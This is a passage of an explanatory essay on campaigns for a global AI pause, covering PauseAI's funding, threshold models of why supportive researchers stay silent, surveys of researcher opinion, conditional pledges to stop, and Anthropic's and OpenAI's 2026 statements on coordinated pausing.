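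These results suggest that campaigns can use policy staff well, but that the staff need not already know the politicians. An adviser who has spent years earning officials' trust might therefore do more good by using it to help pass a law that needs a trusted adviser. Such an adviser would also risk more by asking for a pause, given the stories from Washington about staffers who stop listening. The signatures do not show how politicians would respond to that request, because the statement asked for regulation, not a pause.

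A student with free evenings gives up little by campaigning, but may not add much either if nobody has time to organise new volunteers. PauseAI's leaders say that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month, more than the organisation can take on. They think it lacks the money to train and coordinate them.

### What a donor could pay for

PauseAI's leaders said in mid-2026 that the group would run out of money in October and needed $300,000 a year to survive. With about $1 million it could hire two more organisers, as well as directors of policy, operations and fundraising, and start expanding in Asia. With $3.5 million it could also pay for advertising and for staff to lobby several governments at once.

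PauseAI UK, the British branch, said in its own appeal that it had been relying on money from the global group, which could fund it only until the end of June 2026. Joseph Miller, who runs the branch, put the cost of all its staff and activities at around £100,000 a year. The appeal had raised about £5,000 at the time.

Groups that do other kinds of AI safety work can be much larger. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a budget of $4.1 million for 2026, or $5.1 million with expansion, for a research group of about 13 to 16 people. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. ControlAI is closer in size to Forethought. It reported having fewer than 15 people in 2025, when it began expanding from Britain to the United States, Canada and Germany.

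| Organisation | Main work | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Building a public movement for a pause | About $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026; seeking $1 million to $3.5 million a year |
| PauseAI UK | Protests, events and contact with politicians | About £100,000 a year |
| ControlAI | Briefing politicians and the public on superintelligence | Fewer than 15 people in 2025; seeking $50 million a year |
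| Forethought | Research | $4.1 million to $5.1 million for 2026 |
| Kairos | Recruitment and training | $50 million over two years |

Forethought's smaller budget comes to about $317,000 per full-time position, slightly more than PauseAI needs to survive for a year. A donor with $1 million could pay for about three more people at Forethought or for all of PauseAI's middle plan.

PauseAI's low budget does not prove that it would use more money well. Donors may have overlooked it, or they may have considered it and decided against it. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) takes the first view, calling public advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, so this opinion is informed but not detached. Gates also thinks that the time left to slow AI is probably short,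 and that turning money into results takes time. A donor who agrees has a reason to give soon, but also a reason to doubt how much a new organisation can achieve in time.

Donors can also try to change AI policy through elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, while funds supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An American donor could therefore help elect politicians who favour regulation instead of paying activists to pressure whoever wins. But PauseAI's leaders say that even sympathetic politicians need visible public support before they can act, so the two kinds of spending may work better together.

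PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that their group could take money from better projects. To avoid this, they want to attract donors who would not otherwise fund AI safety, and say they would scale back, hand over their work or merge if something else proved more useful. A donation to PauseAI has a high opportunity cost if the money would otherwise have paid for alignment research, but may have almost none if the donor cares only about stopping AI.

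### Why funders have said yes or no

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave PauseAI US (2024) nothing in its main round, although the group had received several smaller speculative grants. This left PauseAI US with only enough money to last until the end of that year. Elmore has said that funders turn down her applications because they dislike protests, but a refusal could also reflect doubts about a pause, about her organisation or about how its work compared with other applications.

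People who recommend funding these groups have given more specific reasons. The evaluation of ControlAI's work in Parliament concluded that more money for briefing lawmakers was probably among the most cost-effective options available, given how much a few advisers had achieved. Someone who urged donations to PauseAI UK cited its record, its clear plan and its location in London, close to both AI companies and government. These are reasons to fund particular teams, so a donor could accept them and still turn down a weaker group that wanted the same pause.

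A commenter on PauseAI's 2026 appeal thought donors could not judge the global organisation without knowing more about PauseAI US, and asked for a fuller account of the two groups' shared history. PauseAI promised to provide one.

### Helping without changing jobs

Most people who don't campaign full time can still say publicly that a global pause would be good, which takes almost no time from their other work. But ControlAI warns that one statement may not impress politicians, because they expect people who fear human extinction to talk about it loudly and often, and a single signature looks "weak and almost fake" to them. Speaking up repeatedly takes more time, though still far less than running a campaign.

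A few days of help can also be useful. At PauseCon 2026, a conference that PauseAI US held in Washington, volunteers learned to lobby, met congressional staff and protested outside the Capitol. One participant, a MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity, had expected to disagree with PauseAI US more than they did, because online arguments had made the group seem more extreme. Its leaders told volunteers to be polite, obey the law and ask for a global treaty. For politicians who wanted something milder, the leaders suggested a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks. The participant came away more willing to support the group and join similar work.

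This is modest evidence for campaigning. The participant already worked for an organisation that wants to halt superintelligence, so they needed less persuading than someone who thought a pause was premature. They admitted that it was hard to tell what the congressional staff really thought, because being polite is part of the staff's job. They also admitted that the protest attracted little attention from outsiders.

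The conference did show how people with different skills can share the work. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, arranged meetings for at least sixty people, a task the participant considered one of the hardest parts of lobbying. In the participant's favourite meeting, De Simone explained the policy proposals and the participant explained the dangers of AI. Neither had to acquire the other's expertise, and the participant did not have to leave MIRI.

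## The reply that withholding support makes a pause infeasible

Many people who would welcome a global pause do not ask for one because they think it cannot happen. Campaigners reply that this silence helps make it impossible. A researcher who privately favours a pause sees few others calling for one, decides it is unrealistic, and talks about something more modest, such as reporting rules. Officials and other researchers notice that hardly any experts are asking for a pause and conclude that hardly any want one. This makes a pause look even less realistic, which gives other researchers another reason to keep quiet.

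If this is right, people who support a pause in principle can't treat its chances as independent of what they do. When they estimate how much a campaign could add, they are partly predicting what they and people like them will do, and a low estimate could keep them from campaigning and so turn out to be correct. But the argument works only if there are many silent supporters and governments care what they think.

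### How the argument developed

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's 2023 post accused people in AI safety of playing down their wish for a halt. The post is mainly about honesty, but it also bears on what is achievable, because a politician who consulted such people might have heard about safety tests and reporting rules without ever learning that they wanted something much stronger. One reader of an interview with Leahy and Alfour understood them to advise trusting politicians to follow the argument, since politicians don't want to die either. The reader suspected that too few people had tried this.

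In 2025 a computer science student asked on an online forum why people in AI safety who wanted to slow AI down did not publicly support PauseAI. The student thought they should all support it publicly or, if pausing was much more popular than the organisation, somebody should fix the problem.

Some of the answers fit the loop closely. One person wrote that a pause "just isn't going to happen", so anyone who advocates it sounds unreasonable and makes their other opinions easy to ignore. Another publicly supported PauseAI US but felt silly doing it, because long policy reports seem high-status and protests seem low-status, and suspected that a good number of others felt the same way. A third complained that dismissing a pause even in theory narrowed the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public will seriously discuss, and so made other proposals harder to raise.

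Other people's reasons had little to do with feasibility. One pointed out that PauseAI suggested on its website requiring approval for models above a size such as one billion parameters, which the commenter could train personally, and that many harmless models already scored above its 86% limit on MMLU. Another did not think pausing now would clearly be good, because the models then in development did not threaten humanity's existence. Both disagreed with PauseAI's demands rather than secretly supporting them. A third agreed that pausing was more popular than PauseAI, but thought any organisation with a definite plan would put off many people who liked the general idea.

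The most direct version of the argument appeared in September 2025, when two writers urged safety researchers at AI companies to take a public stance. They believed that many people join these companies to make AI safer but would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race. They suggested that researchers could keep their jobs and say that plan A was for everyone to stop and that their own work was plan B. They compared this to the Cold War, when the United States kept building nuclear weapons while making clear that it would prefer both sides to have fewer.

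They thought plan A required *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. They illustrated this with the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Even if all the hunters prefer the stag, each will settle for a rabbit until confident that the others will join in.

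An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable described being in roughly this position. They thought a global moratorium on AI progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement. They would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same and would act on it, but they did not believe that was the case. If they were wrong, people at several companies might be staying in their jobs because each had misjudged the others.

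### Private and public preferences

Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for a situation in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others do. The economist Timur Kuran has studied how people create such situations by hiding what they want. His *Now out of Never* (1991) distinguishes people's private preferences from those they express in public. Before 1989, many Eastern Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule, so their governments looked invincible and everyone, including the people hiding their views, was misled about whether an uprising could succeed. Opposition could then grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear.

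Kuran sees a similar pattern in the history of US race relations. Richard Ngo's *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), a review of three books including one by Kuran, repeats his figures from a 1970s study. Only 18% of white Americans favoured segregation, but 47% believed that most did. In Kuran's account, segregation outlasted white support for it by many years because people did not know that others had also changed their minds.

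It is unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. Ngo doubts that lessons from protests against authoritarian regimes carry over to campaigns against the companies, because those protesters faced violence and coercion. AI researchers have less to fear from speaking up than East Germans did, so their silence is better evidence that they have nothing to say.

Still, researchers do feel some pressure. A former OpenAI employee recalled a vague fear of talking publicly while working there, even during a period when they hardly minded whether they left. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies generally let staff speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause bad headlines. The researcher thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. The Anthropic employee, however, regularly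 said such things inside the company and felt that doing so did them little harm.

Social pressure can also create false support. Kuran believes that after the 1960s many white Americans began to hide their opposition to policies that favoured Black Americans, for fear of being called racist. The September 2025 post called on people concerned about AI to praise researchers who spoke out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who did not. One reader warned that if this became normal, peer pressure would push people to make statements more extreme than their beliefs. Officials would then find those statements as hard to interpret as the current silence.

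### How one person can change the outcome

In a group where everyone is waiting for others, the result can depend on very few people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Rioting, for example, gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

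Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The riot ends with one participant instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter writes that newspapers would report the first event as a riot by a crowd of radicals and the second as the act of a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

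The general rule is:

> r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. People stop joining when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, only 1% of people have a threshold of 1% or lower, so people stop joining at 1%.

Less artificial crowds can behave the same way. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his rule, only about four people in 100 join if the standard deviation is 12, but almost everyone joins if it is 13, because the wider spread includes a few more people willing to join early.

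The same model can describe researchers deciding whether to call for a pause. The invented groups below each have 100 researchers, and those who don't want a pause never call for one. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins the first speaker. Then one of the two people whose threshold is 2 decides to call for a pause without waiting.

| Researchers who privately want a pause | Their thresholds | Speakers at first | Speakers after one person stops waiting |
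|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 30 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 29 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |

An official who looks at these groups at the start sees one speaker in each, although the second person's decision adds anywhere from two speakers to 99. Campaigners are therefore right that silence doesn't prove a lack of support, but it doesn't prove hidden support either.

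Real people don't follow exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, changed the model so that each person only becomes more likely to act as the crowd approaches their threshold:

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here p is the chance that someone acts, T is their threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. Suppose m is 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, and one person in the crowd has broken a window. Each of the two people with a threshold of 2 then has a 45% chance of joining at the next step, so the missing person hardly matters.

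With this small amount of randomness, most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model disappeared. Groups with too few people willing to go first sometimes got started by chance, and the outcome depended more on how much the members wanted it. This weakens the case that a single brave researcher could prompt many others to voice support. If many researchers badly wanted to call for a pause, some would probably have spoken by accident or impulse, and others would have followed. A long silence is therefore at least some evidence that most researchers don't want to call for one.

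However, this assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd. Granovetter recognised that people may see only the people they are connected to. Most AI researchers know more about their own colleagues than about staff at a rival company. If one person speaks up inside each of five companies, each of the five people may think they are alone.

Ngo adds that people's decisions to speak are correlated. Researchers with similar jobs and beliefs are likely to reason in similar ways, so someone who decides to speak has reason to expect that others will too, even if they haven't heard about that person's decision. He thinks people should take this into account when they choose. The Anthropic employee did, and it was a reason to stay, because the employee did not think people at other labs reasoned the same way.

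### Measuring the mistake

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks safety staff at the leading AI companies whether they want a global pause and how many of their colleagues they think want one. Researchers have measured how much people misjudge others' support for climate policy, and found that the error can be very large.

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 to estimate how many Americans worried about climate change and how many supported each of four policies. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year, which the same survey company ran and which described the policies in the same words.

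| Opinion | Actual share of Americans | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| Is at least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Depending on the question, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average American believed almost the reverse. Both Democrats and Republicans made the mistake, and education barely helped. People with doctorates were off by 27 percentage points, compared with 28 for people who had completed twelve years of school without a diploma.

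Politicians' offices may make similar errors. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated their own districts' support for limits on carbon pollution. Visible campaigning may correct the mistake only slightly. In the states with the most environmental protests per person, people's estimates were off by 25.9 points, compared with 28.3 in the states with the fewest. This is only a correlation, so the protests may not have caused even this small difference.

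Sparkman and colleagues suggest that the misperception could be self-fulfilling. People who think their view is unpopular talk about it less and feel more pressure to go along with the supposed majority, which makes organising harder. But the study did not test whether the misperception had held back any law. In August 2022, the month it appeared, the United States enacted the Inflation Reduction Act, its largest investment in clean energy up to then. The misperception had not prevented major legislation, though the act did not include a carbon tax or a requirement for 100% renewable electricity.

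Polls can also overstate support. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* uses list experiments in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones, so they can admit to an unpopular opinion without anyone knowing. If some people hide their doubts about climate change from ordinary pollsters, part of the gap Sparkman and colleagues found may come from inflated poll results. Polls on slowing AI could overstate support in the same way if people think caution is the respectable answer.

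### Whether there are many silent supporters

The replies to the September 2025 post were a small, informal test of its main assumption, and some commenters did favour a pause. One supported "some form of global ban or pause" and had said so many times in conversation, but did not think they had ever written it in public. Another supported a ban of ten years or more if it were "magically enforced", but found it hard to imagine real governments enforcing one.

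Many others did not hold the view the writers had ascribed to them. An OpenAI employee thought that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades were tiny. The employee opposed a pause because they thought it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up for when the pause ended, but would happily support an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence. A signatory of the 2023 letter now thought it premature, and worried that asking for a pause too early would use up the political will for a later one.

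The Google DeepMind researcher thought that a ban "seems nice in theory" but was not remotely achievable, and that governments would probably carry it out badly. They also did not believe alignment was so hard that every plan without a ban was doomed. They asked readers not to assume that companies had corrupted the people who stayed silent, since those people might simply disagree.

Participants disagreed about what would count as support. Another OpenAI employee had written that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe "seems really bad", and wished that people could coordinate not to do it. Readers welcomed this as the kind of statement the post had called for. The DeepMind researcher thought it was much weaker, because even someone strongly opposed to any government ban could agree with it. A count of supporters could therefore vary widely with the wording.

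The wider field of AI research shows little sign of a hidden majority for a pause. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use came first, at 11%. On another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater.

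These answers don't rule out support for a pause. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5%, the median in an earlier survey, and still worry more about criminals using AI. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and they did so in June and July 2024, when AI was much less capable. But the results make it hard to argue that most AI researchers agree with PauseAI and are afraid to say so.

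Some may never have considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Campaigners might persuade these people to support a pause, but changing their minds is slower than showing them that others already agree.

A hidden majority is more plausible among people who work on AI safety, but they are divided too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with specialists, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. It concluded that outsiders may not realise how split the field is on many important questions. If so, outsiders overestimate how much the field agrees, which is the opposite of pluralistic ignorance.

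A later survey is more encouraging for campaigners. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. They put advocacy in the top group of work needing significantly more resources, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14. But advocacy can mean many things, and the survey did not list a pause as a separate option. One respondent said they would have added a pause to the list and given it "much more".

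The sample was also narrow. One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named groups that think differently from the circle the summit mainly drew on, including those around PauseAI and MIRI, but did not know exactly who had been invited. If few people from those two groups attended, pause supporters may have made up a smaller share of the summit than of the field as a whole.

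Even some campaigners doubt that a silent majority supports them. Max Tegmark has argued that the AI safety community is splitting into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, funds a lot of AI safety work. A pause supporter who shared Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money, power and influence was on the side of racing. The admission is somewhat more credible because this person would have liked to find hidden allies.

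The argument for speaking out doesn't depend on a majority doing so, though. The DeepMind researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees publicly asked for everyone to be stopped. A critic agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to discuss, which might over time make it easier for the head of the lab to ask for the same thing.

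### What officials would make of it

The claim that officials notice experts' silence rests mostly on anecdotes. The same critic said that labs often warn of serious risk, but that this is very different from begging the world to stop everyone, including the labs themselves. The critic had heard several elected officials respond to the lack of such a plea. A co-writer of the September 2025 post had heard on good authority that some politicians, once told about the danger, ask whether the experts really support stopping or just want more money for their own projects.

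For this reason, the writer cared less about calls to pause immediately than about a lasting record of what experts would support. The writer's model was a one-sentence statement from 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It was not tied to a date or a particular law, so people can still show it to a politician who thinks that only eccentrics worry about extinction. A similar statement could say that coordinating to stop would be better than racing, and someone who thinks it is too early to pause could sign it.

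The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few more names would matter. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous scientists in the field, was already warning the public, and the companies' chief executives were not asking to be stopped. The researcher thought that even if half the safety staff spoke out, the others would disagree openly, and officials would see a divided profession. Another participant thought governments responded more to evidence than to courage. They believed Washington became more interested in AI after ChatGPT because the public could see what AI could do.

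Governments may also race although they know the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported on a survey of national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute. A majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The 111 respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If people like these already think the risk is too high and the country races anyway, hearing more AI researchers say so may change little. But each of them may also think their colleagues are more comfortable with the risk than they are. In that case, silence within government also helps make a pause infeasible,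 and researchers are not the only people who need to speak.

Governments face a similar problem even when nobody hides anything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the United States and China each do best by copying the other when a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good. They are like two people in Granovetter's square who both have a threshold of 1, so each would join the other but neither will go first. Statements by American researchers do not lower China's threshold. A promise to stop if the other side does might get around this.

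Speaking out can also backfire by showing how little support there is. Ngo's review describes a coup in Ghana in which Jerry Rawlings, a low-level soldier, took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government had broadcast warnings about him and pleaded with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. A public appeal for a pause that attracted only a handful of signatures could do similar damage, because officials who had been unsure how many experts wanted a pause would see how few had signed.

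PauseAI has faced this problem. When a critic compared support for its statement with support for the Future of Life Institute's, Fournes replied that a shorter list of names could reflect limited reach rather than a poor reputation, and noted that the Institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He added that people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position, which hides some of its support. That may be true, but an official who sees only the list can't tell a small campaign with many quiet sympathisers from one with few.

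A private survey would carry less risk. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed asking employees of the leading labs whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. In the threshold model, such a survey could substitute for the missing person in the crowd. If 30 researchers in 100 said yes, they would all learn at the same time that others were willing to sign, and nobody would have to go first. If only three said yes, campaigners would know that they still had to persuade most of their colleagues.

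## Promising to stop if others stop

Researchers who want a pause but don't want to stop alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or slow down that takes effect only if named others do the same. Companies and governments can make such promises too. In 2026 Anthropic came close to making one, and protesters demanded them from the heads of AI companies.

A conditional commitment starts when other people agree to stop, whereas a conditional pause starts when AI shows an agreed sign of danger. Some proposals combine the two. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which frontier developers would all pause when tests found dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

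### Why signing is cheap until enough people sign

Anyone designing a conditional commitment has to decide who would stop, what would trigger the stop, who would check, and what happens if the trigger never comes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge takes effect once 100 researchers sign. Each signer would lose 10 units in pay and career prospects by stopping work for a few months. A stoppage by at least 100 people is worth 30 units to every researcher, including those who keep working, because it slows a race they all fear. A smaller stoppage achieves nothing, so anyone who stops alone loses 10 units.

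| Other people who sign | Result for a researcher who signs | Result for a researcher who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | +20 | 0 |
| 150 | +20 | +30 |

If fewer than 100 people sign, the signers lose nothing because everyone keeps working. The hundredth signature binds all 100 people, and each gives up 10 units for something worth 30. For someone who sees a 5% chance of reaching the threshold, signing carries an expected loss of 0.5 units.

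The pledge removes the risk of stopping alone, but not the temptation to let others stop while you continue. In the last row, a researcher does better by not signing. Given that at least 99 others sign, signing is the better choice on average only if the chance that exactly 99 do is more than one in three. That is unlikely with thousands of potential signers, so the pledge also needs people who want to do their share.

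Companies face less of this temptation because there are few of them. If each of four labs promises to stop only when the other three do, any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing, so no lab can benefit from the pause while openly staying out of it. A lab could still cheat in secret, so promises between companies depend heavily on verification.

Signing is easy, so a signature is also weak evidence of commitment. Someone who is sure that the threshold won't be met can sign just to look responsible. A signature is stronger evidence when the signer might have to stop.

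### A work stoppage by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a researchers' pledge with this kind of threshold. Signers would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. The writer left both numbers open, wanting to ask employees first what they would accept. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

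The organisers would check where each person worked but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, so signers could see the threshold approaching and prepare.

The writer's model was a recent moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Biologists who had pioneered the work agreed to stop because they could not rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers would find it harder to stop. Their employers might fire them, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than losing their jobs. Even signing would carry some risk, because the writer knew of no completely safe way to confirm a signer's work email address.

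The writer initially listed seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each of the seven would let the staff of any one lab block the stoppage by not signing, but leaving labs out would make a stoppage less useful. One commenter expected the labs they trusted least to be only two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI.

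The writer thought that even if too few people signed, this would strengthen the case for government action by showing that the industry could not be left to regulate itself. But an official might instead conclude that researchers were not worried enough to risk their jobs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said in June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It did so in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Favaro and Clark thought that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. If labs had systems for checking on each other, they wrote,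 "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

This is close to a conditional commitment, though "expect" is weaker than "promise". It depends on other developers stopping, and on somebody first building systems that can prove they have stopped. Until those systems exist, Anthropic can keep its word without slowing down. The company said it would help develop them, so its work on verification is one test of how much it wants the conditions met.

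Favaro and Clark wanted any pause to include several well-resourced labs in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. The labs would have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Favaro and Clark left these questions open. They warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly continued might take the lead. A single lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front.

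Four days later, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could catch up. They did not say that OpenAI would stop if others did.

In the same statement, they listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. They thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and argued that people would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. Anthropic was also automating its research, so the two companies' actions differed less than their statements about stopping.

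### What became of Anthropic's earlier promise

Less than four months before the June essay, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 24 February, the remaining commitments to delay now depend on Anthropic's competitors.

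Anthropic has made two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The first commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

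In a third situation, one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to stop if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation it said it was preparing for. Anthropic also decides which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

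The old promise had already weakened before February. According to GovAI, the promise's escape clause at first covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic relax its protections if another developer was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI thought the main change in version 3 was that Anthropic now begins with weaker protections and raises them if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it would begin with strong protections and lower them if others did not keep up.

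Anthropic gave a practical reason for moving away from danger thresholds. By February its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Larger laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished. Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on such uncertain evidence. A promise that depends on what competitors do avoids this problem, but Anthropic then has to find out what they are doing.

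Some people had relied on the old promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the RSP, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it. In the post itself, Karnofsky wrote that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. Both accounts may be true, but an outsider who supported the RSP as a route to a pause was relying on it for something that was not its designers' main aim.

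GovAI thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted other companies or governments to act. It did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high but carried on. Still, GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be open about the change than to maintain a promise it would probably not have kept. Anthropic might not keep to the June essay either, since it could revise its position again before anyone builds a way to verify a pause.

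### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said the world might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

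The signers asked only that the US government back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, according to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Those tools would make it possible to carry out commitments like Anthropic's. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, and none of them promised to stop work under any conditions.

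According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz thought xAI was the one company conspicuously missing.

The copy that akrolsmir saved on 28 July had 1,134 signatures, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Simon Willison's Weblog.

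Support varied a great deal between companies. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared an early count of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor measure of opinion. Some employees may not have seen the letter by then, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. But signing was also much easier at a company whose chief executive had signed.

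### Different views behind one text

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left public comments. Their comments reveal how much the signers disagreed, but the group is too small and too self-selected to show how common each view was.

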